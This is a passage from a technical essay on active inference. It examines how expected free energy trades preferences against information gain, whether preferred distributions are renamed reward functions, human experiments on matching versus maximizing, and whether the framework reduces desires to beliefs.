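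The difference comes from how strongly the preferred distribution weights the good outcome relative to information. Moving from A to B lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.1. In the goal term, this is a loss of 0.1 times the logarithm of $\tilde{P}(\text{good})/\tilde{P}(\text{bad})$, which is 0.139 for the mild preference and 0.294 for the sharp one. The information gain is 0.205 for either agent. The loss and the gain are equal at $\tilde{P}(\text{good}) \approx 0.886$, and above that the agent gives up the information. Sweeney and colleagues note that preferences and information gain share a unit, because both are logarithms of probabilities. The two can therefore be added together, but specifying how much an agent wants something also fixes how much it will sacrifice for information.

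These scores are close, so choice precision matters. The agent with the mild preference takes B only 52% of the time at $\gamma = 1$, but 66% at $\gamma = 10$.

The agent pulls only once, so it can't use what it learns from B. An agent that just wanted as many good outcomes as possible would value information only for later pulls. If the hidden state stays the same, such an agent should start with A when it has one, two or three pulls, and with B only when it has four or more. Expected free energy includes the value of information even on the last pull. Using it to model people therefore makes the substantive assumption that they value information they can't use, which may be true of curious people.

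More oddly, a mild preference can lead the agent to turn down a certain good outcome for an 80% chance of one. Suppose the agent with $\tilde{P}(\text{good}) = 0.8$ has a lever that always yields the good outcome. Pulling it involves no ambiguity and a risk of $\log(1/0.8)$, so it scores 0.223. The agent can instead take a gamble in which a hidden coin, weighted to come up well 80% of the time, fixes the outcome, and the outcome reveals how the coin landed. The forecast then matches the preferred distribution exactly and there is no ambiguity, so the gamble scores 0 and the agent takes it. If the modeler had described the same 80% chance as noise in the observation, with no hidden coin, the gamble would have scored 0.500 and the agent would have pulled the lever.

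A preferred probability of 0.8 can act as a target frequency, so a modeler who meant it only as "fairly important" may get an agent that deliberately misses the preferred outcome a fifth of the time. Setting the probability closer to 1 reduces this effect but makes the agent less willing to explore.

### The same goal in four forms

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the form of the preferred distribution matters when the goal stays the same. Their agents start in the top left square of a 3×3 grid without obstacles and must reach the bottom right. They can see where they are but must learn what their moves do. Each episode has five time steps, so an agent that makes no mistakes reaches the goal at the last step. Of the 256 possible plans of four moves, six reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right.

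Torresan and colleagues varied the preferred distribution, which here is over states, in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it according to each square's distance from the target. With goal shaping, the agent has a different distribution for each time step, and together these mark out a route. Without it, the agent uses a single distribution, built around the final square, at every step. The researchers trained 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

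| Preferred distribution | Agents that reached the goal | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All of them, from episode 8 onward | Settled on one |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn; below 100% in several episodes after the 17th | Settled on one |
| Soft, without goal shaping | At least 60% in most episodes, after a steep drop near episode 50 | Found all six |
| Hard, without goal shaping | Much the same, with a milder drop | Found all six |

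Without goal shaping, agents with soft preferences reached the goal 15% of the time and those with hard preferences 14.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. If so, the highest possible score is 20%, and the agents succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes, respectively. With ten agents of each kind, that difference is too small to justify recommending soft preferences in general.

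The agents that did best learned the least about the grid, because they had a route from the start and kept to it. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the other agents might cope better if a path were blocked, but the experiment did not test this. The advantage of goal shaping is also less impressive because the modelers had already solved much of the navigation problem when they wrote the sequence of preferences. The training forces similarly supplied part of the solution for the mountain car.

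The drop near episode 50 reveals a flaw in how risk scores unfamiliar plans. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent knows that a plan will put it on a wrong square at some step, the risk for that step is 4.61. If it has no idea where the plan leads, its forecast is spread evenly over the nine squares, and the risk is only 1.91 per step. A familiar, successful route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of about 13.9. A plan that the agent knows nothing about has a total of about 7.6 over the same four steps, so it looks much better.

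Torresan and colleagues found this pattern in the agents without goal shaping, which sometimes rated plans that failed above plans that worked. Soft preferences reduce the problem. The agents were also partly protected because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, instead of following the single best plan. When an agent tried an overrated plan, it at least learned where the plan led. Still, an agent can move away from its goal out of ignorance, even though its score is meant to measure how well a plan serves that goal.

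### Who writes the distribution

In their 2016 paper with the owl, Friston and colleagues describe preferences as simply the outcomes that an agent or its phenotype expects to encounter. Sweeney and colleagues hold a similar view, but in their formal treatment the preferred distribution is fixed and supplied from outside.

In simulations, the person who builds the model supplies the preferred distribution. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use a five-location maze with a reward at the end of either the left or the right arm. They give every location equal preference until the last time step, when they favor the arm that holds the reward. They set the strength of this preference to 2, a value that neither the maze nor the free-energy principle determines. This gives the rewarded arm a probability of about 0.65 and each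 other location about 0.09.

When modelers treat an environment's reward as another observation, they specify high reward as the preferred one. The agent's preferences then depend on how someone designed the reward. The agent in effect has goal shaping if the designer rewarded each bit of progress, but not if the reward comes only at the end. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preferred distribution effectively amounts to designing a reward function. This comparison has a precise mathematical form.

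The formalism can still describe choice when the modeler supplies the preferences, just as economists write down utility functions without explaining where they come from. But a successful simulation of this kind does not explain how a creature came to have its preferences.

### Does the score follow from the free-energy principle?

The information term has been part of the appeal of active inference. Reinforcement-learning researchers often have to add a bonus for exploration to their objective, whereas expected free energy seems to include one already. Friston and colleagues argue for expected free energy from the premise that everything an agent does minimizes free energy. An agent's beliefs about its plans determine its actions, which determine what it will observe. So the agent should believe from the outset that it will follow plans that minimize its future free energy. If it believed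 otherwise, it would choose plans that raised its free energy, which contradicts the premise. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) similarly presents a plan's score as the total variational free energy the agent expects the plan to produce.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument does not single out expected free energy. They ask what variational free energy would look like if one simply carried it over to future observations. It should still measure the divergence between a posterior belief and a model, and it should still be an upper bound on surprise, because surprise is what the principle says agents must keep down. Their candidate is the free energy of the future:

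$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\log Q(s \mid o) - \log \tilde{P}(o,s)\big]$$

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\log Q(s \mid \pi) - \log \tilde{P}(o,s)\big]$$

In both lines, $\tilde{P}(o,s)$ is the agent's model with its preferences built in. If it equals $\tilde{P}(o)\,Q(s \mid o)$, the lower line is the same $G$ as before. The formulas differ only in the belief that appears first, which the agent holds after the observation in the upper line and before it in the lower line. The difference between them is the expected information gain. Subtracting this gain from the free energy of the future gives the expected free energy, so in this derivation the curiosity comes from the subtraction.

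In the lever example, with preferences built in as above, the free energy of the future is the goal term alone, 0.639 for A and 0.778 for B. The agent with the mild preference takes A, and the information from B doesn't affect B's score. Millidge and colleagues put the preferences into the likelihood instead, so information gain counts against an action, and they conclude that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. If the preferred likelihood is the same in both hidden states, B's score rises to 0.983. How strongly the quantity discourages exploration depends on how the modeler builds the preferences in, but neither version gives the agent a reason to explore.

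Their point about the bound seems to me more damaging. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, so reducing it limits how large surprise can be. Expected free energy is normally lower than expected surprise, by the amount of the information gain. When the agent with the mild preference switches from A to B, its expected free energy falls from 0.639 to 0.573, but its expected surprise under its preferred distribution rises from 0.639 to 0.778. An agent whose basic task was to avoid surprise would therefore stay with A.

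Millidge and colleagues start instead from the idea that an agent should minimize the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it desires. Their "free energy of the expected future" compares an accurate model with a temporary copy that the agent has biased toward its preferences. It has the same information term as expected free energy and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made the observation, so one objective can serve both perception and planning.

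They offer it as a fairly simple replacement for expected free energy, but it can change what an agent does. It also favors states with noisy observations. When the agent's posterior is exact, the credit for noise and the information term together reduce the score to risk. That risk is 0.028 for lever A and 0.105 for lever B, so the agent with the mild preference now takes A instead of B, even though the information term is the same in both objectives.

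#### Derivations from 2025 and 2026

Nuijten and colleagues try to close the gap from the other side. They keep variational free energy as the only objective and change the model that the agent uses for planning. The model contains the usual forecasts and preferences, together with some additional "epistemic priors":

- a prior over plans that favors plans leaving many future states open;
- a prior over states that favors states with predictable observations;
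- a prior over pairs of states and observations that favors pairs from which the agent would learn most about its model.

Minimizing variational free energy under this enlarged model means minimizing the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term that penalizes departures from the agent's ordinary model. A 2025 preprint of the same title claimed that this result realigns the theory with the free-energy principle.

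The mathematics shows that one can write this kind of planning as variational inference, not that a free-energy minimizer has to plan this way. Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the epistemic priors to produce expected free energy. An agent without these priors would still minimize variational free energy, but it would not be curious. The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is trying to compute, so the agent has to search for beliefs consistent with the priors that those beliefs produce. In the paper's tests, this search converged reliably.

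Their own comparison includes such agents. In the maze with two arms, a cue in a side location reveals where the reward is. The agent with the epistemic priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two agents without these priors never visited the cue and found the reward 48% and 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

A second maze made the agent's movements partly random. The agent could earn a reward of 1 by learning which goal was correct and adjusting its moves as it went, or take a safe reward of 0.33. The agent with the epistemic priors again succeeded every time. An agent that used expected free energy to score fixed sequences of actions visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and succeeded in 61%. Its score already gave credit for information, but it planned by scoring each sequence separately, so it could not account for being able to react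 to the cue later. It therefore undervalued going there, which led to its failures.

Sweeney and colleagues make a more modest claim for the score, calling the minimization of expected free energy "a modeling postulate", comparable to the assumption that people maximize expected utility. They add that its mathematical form is not arbitrary, because similar quantities emerge when physicists describe the paths of random systems interacting with their surroundings, but they leave that derivation aside. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise says that planning emerges from placing priors over paths so as to minimize expected free energy, so the tendency to minimize it is one of the modeler's assumptions.

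Treating the score as a postulate leaves it open to testing, which helps anyone who wants to apply it to people. Researchers can then use data to estimate how curious a given person is and how much they will give up to learn something, though the data will not always be informative. In the third environment that Nuijten and colleagues tried, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room, and it comes across the key and the door as it moves around. The agent with the epistemic priors succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes, and so did one of the agents without them.

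## Whether a preferred distribution is a reward function renamed

Torresan and colleagues concluded that someone who specifies a preferred distribution is in effect designing a reward function. For a finite set of observations, a simple formula connects the two. A modeler can turn any reward function $r(o)$ into a preferred distribution by exponentiating each reward and dividing by the total:

$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{\exp r(o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp r(o')}$$

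Conversely, any preferred distribution that gives every observation nonzero probability yields a reward function, $r(o) = \log \tilde{P}(o) + c$, where the modeler can choose any constant $c$.

Suppose a person's preferred distribution over afternoon drinks is 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. Taking natural logarithms gives rewards of −0.223 for tea and −1.609 for coffee. Adding 2 to both rewards makes them positive but leaves the distribution unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. That difference is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, because tea's preferred probability is four times coffee's.

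The constant is no longer harmless when plans differ in length. A log probability is never positive, so if the agent sums its scores over steps, each extra step lowers the total, even a step with tea. This gives an agent that can end the task early a reason to do so, which it would not have if the modeler had added 2 to every reward.

Sajid and colleagues accept the translation, and say that contrasting reward with log preference is "in one sense" a false distinction. They also claim that active inference avoids the problem of badly specified reward functions because it replaces the reward with beliefs about preferred outcomes. The formula makes this hard to accept, since a designer who would have given a robot the wrong reward function can just as easily give it the wrong preferred distribution. The agent can instead learn its preferences, by coming to prefer the outcomes it discovers it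 can achieve. The designer then doesn't have to specify them, but Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may settle into a niche that, in reinforcement learning terms, minimizes reward.

The formula translates the numbers attached to outcomes, but an agent also needs a rule for using them. An agent that minimizes expected free energy does not simply maximize the average of those numbers. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) shows how close the two rules are. It treats negative expected free energy as a value function, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward. The reward for each step is the log preference of the observation plus a term for information. The resulting equation closely resembles the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state in reinforcement learning. But the information term depends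 on what the agent believed before and after the observation, so two people with the same tastes can drink the same tea and receive different rewards because one of them learned more from it.

### Tea for certain, or probably tea

The person can have tea for certain or enter a lottery that gives tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2. They will see which drink they get. Someone who maximizes expected log preference takes the tea, which scores −0.223 against −0.500 for the lottery. Expected free energy also includes a bonus for the lottery's uncertain outcome, which brings the lottery's score to 0, against 0.223 for the tea. An agent that minimizes expected free energy therefore takes the lottery, because this matches its forecast to its preferred distribution. The agent with the levers likewise gave up a certain good outcome for an 80% chance of one.

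No reward function over drinks would make a maximizer choose this way. The lottery's expected reward is an average of the rewards for tea and coffee, so it cannot exceed both. Yet the matcher ranks tea above coffee and the lottery above both. The matcher can be described as maximizing a reward only if that reward depends on the forecast, for instance as $\log \tilde{P}(o) - \log Q(o \mid \pi)$. Under this formula, a cup of tea is worth less to someone who was certain of getting it than to someone who was unsure.

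The matcher favors uncertainty each day about which drink it will get, which is different from a taste for variety. Over five afternoons, five daily lotteries have a total score of 0 and tea every day scores 1.116, where lower is better. Tea on four days and coffee on Friday gives exactly the preferred proportions, but it scores 2.502 because the change is planned. Modeling someone who gets tired of tea requires preferences that depend on what the person drank earlier in the week.

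Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change a reward maximizer's choices, but it may change a matcher's. Let $\beta$ be the factor by which the modeler multiplies the rewards before converting them into a preferred distribution.

| $\beta$ | Preferred probability of tea | Score of certain tea | Score of the 80/20 lottery | Matcher takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.044 | Lottery |
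| 1 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.000 | Lottery |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.061 | 0.115 | Tea |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.887 | Tea |

The maximizer takes the tea in every row, while the matcher switches at a $\beta$ of about 1.8. This same scale determined which of the two levers an agent would pull. A modeler who knows only that a person likes tea better than coffee, or even that the gap is twice as large as the gap between coffee and water, still doesn't know $\beta$, which affects what the matcher will do.

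In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge and Seth (2021) call the two rules evidence objectives and divergence objectives. Evidence objectives correspond to maximizing reward or utility. Divergence objectives minimize the distance between the futures an agent expects and those it desires, and Millidge and Seth trace information-seeking to these. They suggest that divergence objectives could also explain probability matching in human choice. If a light comes on to the left 80% of the time and to the right otherwise, people guessing the side often guess left about 80% of the time. They are then right 68% of the time, whereas always guessing left would make them right 80% of the time.

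People in these guessing tasks match how often each light comes on, while the tea drinker matches a distribution of their own preferences. So a preference-based explanation of the guesses must also include a reason why people's preferences would copy the frequencies of the lights.

### When an active-inference agent maximizes reward

The bottom row of the table suggests that a matcher with a large enough $\beta$ behaves like a maximizer. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They assume that the agent knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and they define the preferred distribution over states by the exponential formula with scale $\beta$. When $\beta$ grows without limit, which they call the zero-temperature limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy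 also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes one that leaves its future states most uncertain. The result also holds when states are hidden, provided the agent infers them exactly, and the tie-break then also favors sequences that yield informative observations.

The theorem is about what happens as $\beta$ grows, and it would fail for an agent at the limit, where the preferred distribution gives all its probability to the best outcome. If tea is the best drink, coffee and boiling water both have a preferred probability of 0, and an agent that can't get tea has no way to choose between them. With a large but finite $\beta$, the preferred distribution still gives coffee a much higher probability than boiling water.

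Choosing the best fixed sequence of actions can also earn less reward than choosing the best plan of any kind, because a good plan often depends on what happens along the way. Suppose a nearby café has tea on 60% of days. Two more cafés are farther away. Exactly one of them has tea on any given day, with even odds, and a person can see which from the street corner between them. Someone who plans to look and then choose is certain to get tea. But an agent that compares fixed sequences gives each of the distant cafés a 50% chance, so with a sharp enough preference for tea it goes to the nearby one and never reaches the corner, where it could have revised its plan.

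Da Costa and colleagues therefore find that the standard scheme is guaranteed to make the best decisions only when it plans one step ahead. Reinforcement learning instead uses backward induction, which works out the best last action for every possible situation, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. A newer form of active inference, called sophisticated inference, scores each action by assuming that the agent will respond to later events by again minimizing expected free energy. In the zero-temperature limit, this coincides with backward induction and maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. Da Costa and colleagues caution that the published version may not achieve this in practice, because it generally infers hidden states only approximately to keep computation manageable.

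These results show that active inference can reproduce reward maximization when $\beta$ is so large that matching and curiosity no longer affect the choice. They therefore do not make the two equivalent for a person with mild preferences.

### What the information term makes up for

A reward maximizer can also seek information. At the corner between the cafés, looking helps anyone who wants tea, because it raises their chance of getting it from 50% to 100%. The standard decision model captures this, as it did for the owl, if the agent's belief is used as the state. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, describes both active inference agents and reward maximizers this way and compares them.

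Wei's reward maximizer plans on the expectation that it will update its beliefs when observations arrive. The standard active-inference agent does update its beliefs once it acts, but it plans as if it won't, so it undervalues information. Its objective also includes a direct bonus for information, which the reward maximizer's lacks, and Wei argues that this bonus partly compensates for the flaw in planning.

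In the café example, suppose the agent gives tea four times the preferred probability of no tea. The nearby café's better odds are then worth 0.139 in the goal term, one tenth of log 4. The information terms favor a distant café by 0.713, because the agent expects to learn something both at the corner and on arrival. So it walks to the corner, sees where the tea is, and gets it. If tea instead has 2,000 times the preferred probability of no tea, the nearby café's advantage grows to 0.760 and outweighs the information. The agent then chooses the nearby café and goes without tea on 40% of days, even though its preference for tea is stronger.

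Wei's main result puts a ceiling on how much reward each agent loses compared with the best possible one. Let $J^*$ be the best achievable total reward and $\delta$ the discount factor. An agent that plans without expecting to learn, and gets no credit for information, has a total $J_{\text{naive}}$, and the active-inference agent has $J_{\text{EFE}}$. Then

$$J^* - J_{\text{naive}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\delta} + \frac{(C+1)\,\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\delta)^2}\, I$$

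$$J^* - J_{\text{EFE}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\delta} + \frac{(C+1)\,\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\delta)^2}\, I - \frac{C+1}{1-\delta}\, I$$

Here $I$ is the average information gain along the best agent's path, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $C$ limits how much more often the other agents visit any situation than the best agent does. The number $\epsilon$ measures how poor the best agent's actions look by the naive agent's standards. The subtracted term in the lower line is the credit for information.

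The improvement is modest. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an $R_{\max}$ of 1, the subtracted term removes one ninth of the term before it. A lower upper bound on the loss also doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Wei assumes that the agents expect an information gain of at least 2 from every action they consider. An agent's expected information gain can't exceed its uncertainty, which is at most $\log n$ with $n$ hidden states, so the assumption requires at least eight states and an agent that never runs out of things to learn. Neither the lever example nor the café example satisfies it. Wei calls the assumption conservative, and notes that in many practical problems the value of information soon declines, so all three agents behave almost alike.

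Credit for information can also lead an agent away from its task. Suppose one café is silent and serves tea, while another serves coffee and has a radio that announces the roll of a fair eight-sided die every minute. The agent doesn't care what the numbers are. If its preferred probabilities are 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee, tea is better by 1.386 a minute, but the agent gets credit of log 8, or 2.079, for the information in each roll. It therefore stays in the coffee café for as long as the radio plays. Doubling the scale of its preferences for drinks raises the advantage of tea to 2.773, and the agent then chooses the tea café.

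Wei rules out such cases by assuming the reward is large enough to outweigh the distraction. The agent gets more credit for information when it is more uncertain, so it may do better by its own score when it has a lot left to learn, whereas an ordinary reward maximizer never gains from knowing less.

Sophisticated inference makes the credit for information gain harder to justify as a correction. An agent that already plans to use what it learns counts the full practical value of information, and the credit is added on top. Wei writes the resulting objective as the sum of reward and a second term, which is information gain divided by a scale parameter that plays the role of $\beta$. The agent purely maximizes reward only in the limit as this parameter goes to infinity.

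### Rewards as evidence of success

Reinforcement learning has its own way of turning rewards into probabilities, called control as inference. In Levine's (2018) account, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the modeler leaves the agent's forecasts unchanged and adds a yes-or-no variable at each time step for whether the agent's situation $s$ and action $a$ were "optimal". The probability of a yes is $\exp r(s,a)$, where $r$ is the reward, shifted so that it is never above 0. The agent then infers which actions it would be taking if every step were optimal.

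An agent that takes success for granted can be reckless. Suppose it must choose between a sure reward of −3 and a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is −9, but the logarithm of its probability of being "optimal" is −2.30, compared with −3 for the sure option, so the agent gambles. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it has some control over chance. He fixes this by holding the agent's model of the world fixed and letting it infer only its own actions. The agent then maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, so it behaves somewhat randomly, but less so as the rewards get larger.

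With the drinks rewards, this agent chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, as does an active-inference agent with a choice precision of 1. The two agents differ when choosing between certain tea and the 80/20 lottery. Levine's agent takes the tea 57% of the time, because it still favors the option with the higher expected reward. An active-inference agent with the same preferences favors the lottery, and with high choice precision it takes the lottery almost every time. They differ because Levine's objective includes a bonus for unpredictable actions, whereas expected free energy includes one for unpredictable outcomes.

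*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces this difference to where each framework puts the reward. Active inference puts it in the agent's prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in the likelihood of the added variable. Bayes' rule connects priors and likelihoods, and converting one into the other here produces an information gain term. To check this, Millidge and colleagues built a version of active inference with the reward in the likelihood. The information term disappeared, and with a suitable choice of likelihood the objective matched that of control as inference in fully observed problems.

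Whether the same reward function produces a curious agent therefore depends on where the modeler puts it. Under control as inference, the agent explores only by acting at random, so it might reach the corner between the cafés by luck but would not go there to look. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reports "a clear and simple shortcoming" in Levine's approach. Sajid and colleagues say it fails to account for uncertainty about how good each action is, which leads the agent to dither.

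### Whether people match or maximize

*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested the two accounts with choices between snack lotteries. Twenty students at the University of Salzburg were asked to go without food for at least three and a half hours beforehand. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of that student's ranking. The students then made 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and played out the lottery the student had chosen.

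If a person likes four snacks equally, a reward maximizer has no reason to choose a lottery among all four rather than one of them for certain. A matcher does, because the forecast for the four-snack lottery has an entropy of 1.386 nats and the forecast for the certain snack has an entropy of zero. In half the trials, the researchers made the expected ratings of the two lotteries similar so that this difference would show.

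Schwartenbeck and colleagues predicted each person's choices from the differences in expected rating, entropy, and risk (the variance of the ratings within a lottery). Both expected rating and entropy helped predict choices. Entropy had a significant positive effect in 14 of the 20 people and a significant negative effect in three. A model comparison that penalized the extra parameter gave a 0.99 probability that the regression with entropy was more common among people like these than the one without it.

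They also fitted two full models of choice: a matching model, which minimized the divergence from a preferred distribution, and one that maximized expected utility. When the researchers estimated choice precision separately for each person, the matching model fitted better overall. It fitted 15 of the 20 people better, two of them by a tiny margin. One person accounted for about two thirds of its total advantage, but it still fitted better overall without that person. When the researchers used one fixed precision for everyone, the matching model fitted 12 people better, but the expected utility model fitted slightly better in total. Most of these students favored larger lotteries, but the case for the full matching model depends on how the researchers set choice precision.

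In trials where the matching model predicted a clear preference for one lottery and expected utility did not, 75% of responses were for that lottery. The researchers had estimated the models' parameters from the same people's choices, which weakens this evidence for the matching model.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for larger lotteries as keeping one's options open. But the students didn't get to choose among the snacks later. One was picked at random, so the extra options had no practical use. This makes the finding more interesting, since an ordinary reward maximizer would value extra options only if it could choose among them later. There are other possible explanations, though. For example, a screen with four snacks may simply look like a better offer than a screen with one.

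A second experiment removed the food. Nineteen people chose between sets of one to four colors and then saw one color from their set as a square on the screen. They also favored the larger sets. Hunger or uncertainty about the taste of a snack is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but the larger sets still put more items on the screen. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say their framework could put a preference for more items on the screen in context, and they accept that a utility model could include a bonus for entropy. They object that such a bonus would be ad hoc, whereas active inference requires it. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* instead interprets the result as support for extending utility maximization.

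In the experiment, people mostly chose among snacks that they valued about equally and neither loved nor disliked. Matching makes a bolder prediction about favorites. A matcher should turn down a certain favorite for an even chance of getting either it or a worse snack, as long as the favorite's preferred probability is less than four times the other's. Offering people clear favorites would test whether they give up something they want for an uncertain outcome, provided the researchers had measured the strength of the preference in some other way.

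Later studies of surprise in human choice bear on this only indirectly. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose that surprise makes an outcome less valuable, so people avoid risk more when outcomes often surprise them. This and the snack experiment's finding could both be true of the same person, despite seeming to conflict, because Sumiya and Katahira measure surprise by how far a reward differs from the expected reward. A student who likes four snacks equally can be unsure which one they will get and still know almost exactly how much they will enjoy it.

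In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, people made two decisions at a time and then saw the rewards. The researchers compared a surprise-minimizing model with four alternatives that lacked its way of inferring which decision had led to which reward. This tests how people learn what caused a reward, and someone could learn this way whether they were maximizing reward or matching a preferred distribution.

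Da Costa and colleagues cite a larger body of evidence that people explore, both at random and to learn, instead of always taking the best option they know. They add that this does not contradict reward maximization, because information usually brings more reward in the long run. Experiments on exploration can separate the accounts only if participants know they will never be able to use what they learn. The color experiment comes close to this, since participants earned nothing by learning which color would appear. However, it measured only a preference for larger sets, not what people would give up to have one.

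## Whether expecting and wanting remain distinct

The exponential formula turns a reward function into a preferred distribution and back, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether C is better understood as beliefs or desires. Many philosophers of action think the difference matters. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, a person acts because they want something and believe the action will help them get it. Junker and colleagues break the view into three claims: explaining why someone takes a means to an end requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires move people to act. They use "desire" broadly, for anything from thirst to the judgment that a chess position looks good.

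Philosophers often describe the difference between expecting and wanting as one of direction of fit. Suppose a traveler writes a packing list, and a customs officer later writes an inventory of the same suitcase. If the case has one shirt fewer than is written down, the traveler adds a shirt, but the officer corrects the inventory. A belief is like the inventory in that a mismatch with the world is a reason to change the belief, while a desire is like the packing list in that a mismatch is a reason to change the world.

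In their textbook *Active Inference* (2022), Parr, Pezzulo and Friston claim that their theory needs only beliefs. In a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, they write that an agent using expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences. Preferring a course of action then means believing that one will take it and encounter its results. They write that "this replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief" and admit that the replacement looks strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning.

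### One state in two roles

A single state has trouble being both a belief and a desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) point out in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that when a person reaches for a mug, one state cannot represent both that the hand is at the person's side and that the person would like it to be holding the mug. If the prediction is fixed, as in the earlier case of the raised arm, the brain can move the arm only by misjudging where it is. Yet people do track their arms, and they correct a visually guided reach partway through when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

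Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of processing in the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, and that people achieve goals by reducing errors of some kind. They object to a theory in which no level makes the distinction. They suggest that newer models could restore the distinction by using one set of predictions about the world and another about the agent's possible actions, but they wrote in 2020 that theorists had not taken this step.

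### The argument from C

Junker and colleagues find the distinction already present in the discrete model. Their argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that minimizes expected free energy uses C as a benchmark. It ranks a plan higher the closer the plan's forecast outcomes come to its preferred outcomes.
2. The agent updates its beliefs about the world, in A and B, without thereby changing C.
3. A state that guides choice in this way, and that the agent does not revise when it learns how the world is, has the role that Humeans assign to desire.
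4. So C contains desires, even if the literature calls its contents prior beliefs.

They illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. The agent does not at first know the colors of the places around it. As it explores, it finds only blue and correctly infers that it lives in a blue world. C does not change, so the agent still prefers red even though it knows its world is blue.

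An example with invented numbers shows what this preference still does. Suppose C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1, and the agent expects red with probability 0.01 if it stays in the places it knows. It then learns of a door with a 30% chance of red behind it. If the agent sees colors without error, only risk matters, and the risk is 2.22 for staying and 1.03 for going through the door, so it goes through. A second agent with the same beliefs but the opposite preference has a risk of 0.07 for staying and 0.15 for the door, so it stays. Because the two agents share the same beliefs, those beliefs cannot explain why they choose differently.

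The word "benchmark" in the first premise keeps the argument from implying that every habit is a desire. The habit prior also guides choice, and an agent can update it separately from A and B. But a habit favors a plan whatever its expected outcomes, whereas C affects the choice only through those outcomes.

C may still not contain everything that motivates the agent. Sajid and colleagues gave one agent a flat C, so that it preferred no outcome to any other, and put it on a 3×3 grid representing a frozen lake. One of two squares held a Frisbee and the other a hole, but the agent did not know which was which. It was equally likely to end up at either, because finding one would also reveal the location of the other. They expect such an agent to lose its sense of purpose once it knows the layout. Until then, it acts to gain information, although C contains no preference for information. A Humean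 can reply that the desire to find out lies in the scoring rule, which credits plans for what the agent would learn. This reply works if a desire is simply a disposition to act in a certain way, but then C does not contain everything the agent wants.

A defender of the reduction could reject the third premise and read C as a belief about what kind of creature the agent is, namely one that typically sees red. Junker and colleagues consider this reading and reply that C still functions as a desire in the model. Another problem with the reading is that evidence about what is typical of the agent's kind could change what the agent wants. If a 60-year-old woman learns from a health survey that most people her age have sore joints, she should change her belief about what is typical of people like her, but the survey gives her no reason to prefer sore joints.

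Junker and colleagues also cite David Lewis's remark that "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. The two agents at the door fit this remark. Lewis's formal argument bears less directly on active inference, because he aimed it at the view that wanting something is believing it to be good. Active inference instead reduces wanting to expecting, and someone can expect a thing without believing that it is good.

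### What is left of the reduction

The textbook passage sounds less radical when "belief" is read in its technical sense. Junker and colleagues note that in Bayesian statistics, a belief is just a probability distribution over a set of states. The distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it, just as the same words could be a packing list or an inventory.

The agent's bets can show which distribution is a belief in the everyday sense. Suppose the agent that prefers red also cares about money, and someone offers it a ticket that pays one dollar if the next thing it sees in its familiar surroundings is red. Its forecast gives red a probability of 0.01, so it should pay about one cent. If it used C as a forecast, it would pay up to 90 cents and almost always lose.

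The reduction is then a claim about how agents encode desires, and it still has consequences. For example, preferred probabilities must sum to 1, so an agent cannot make every outcome more preferred at once. The brain may also use similar circuits for preferences and expectations, which an experiment could investigate. But none of this shows that an agent has no desires, because two different things can be encoded in the same format.

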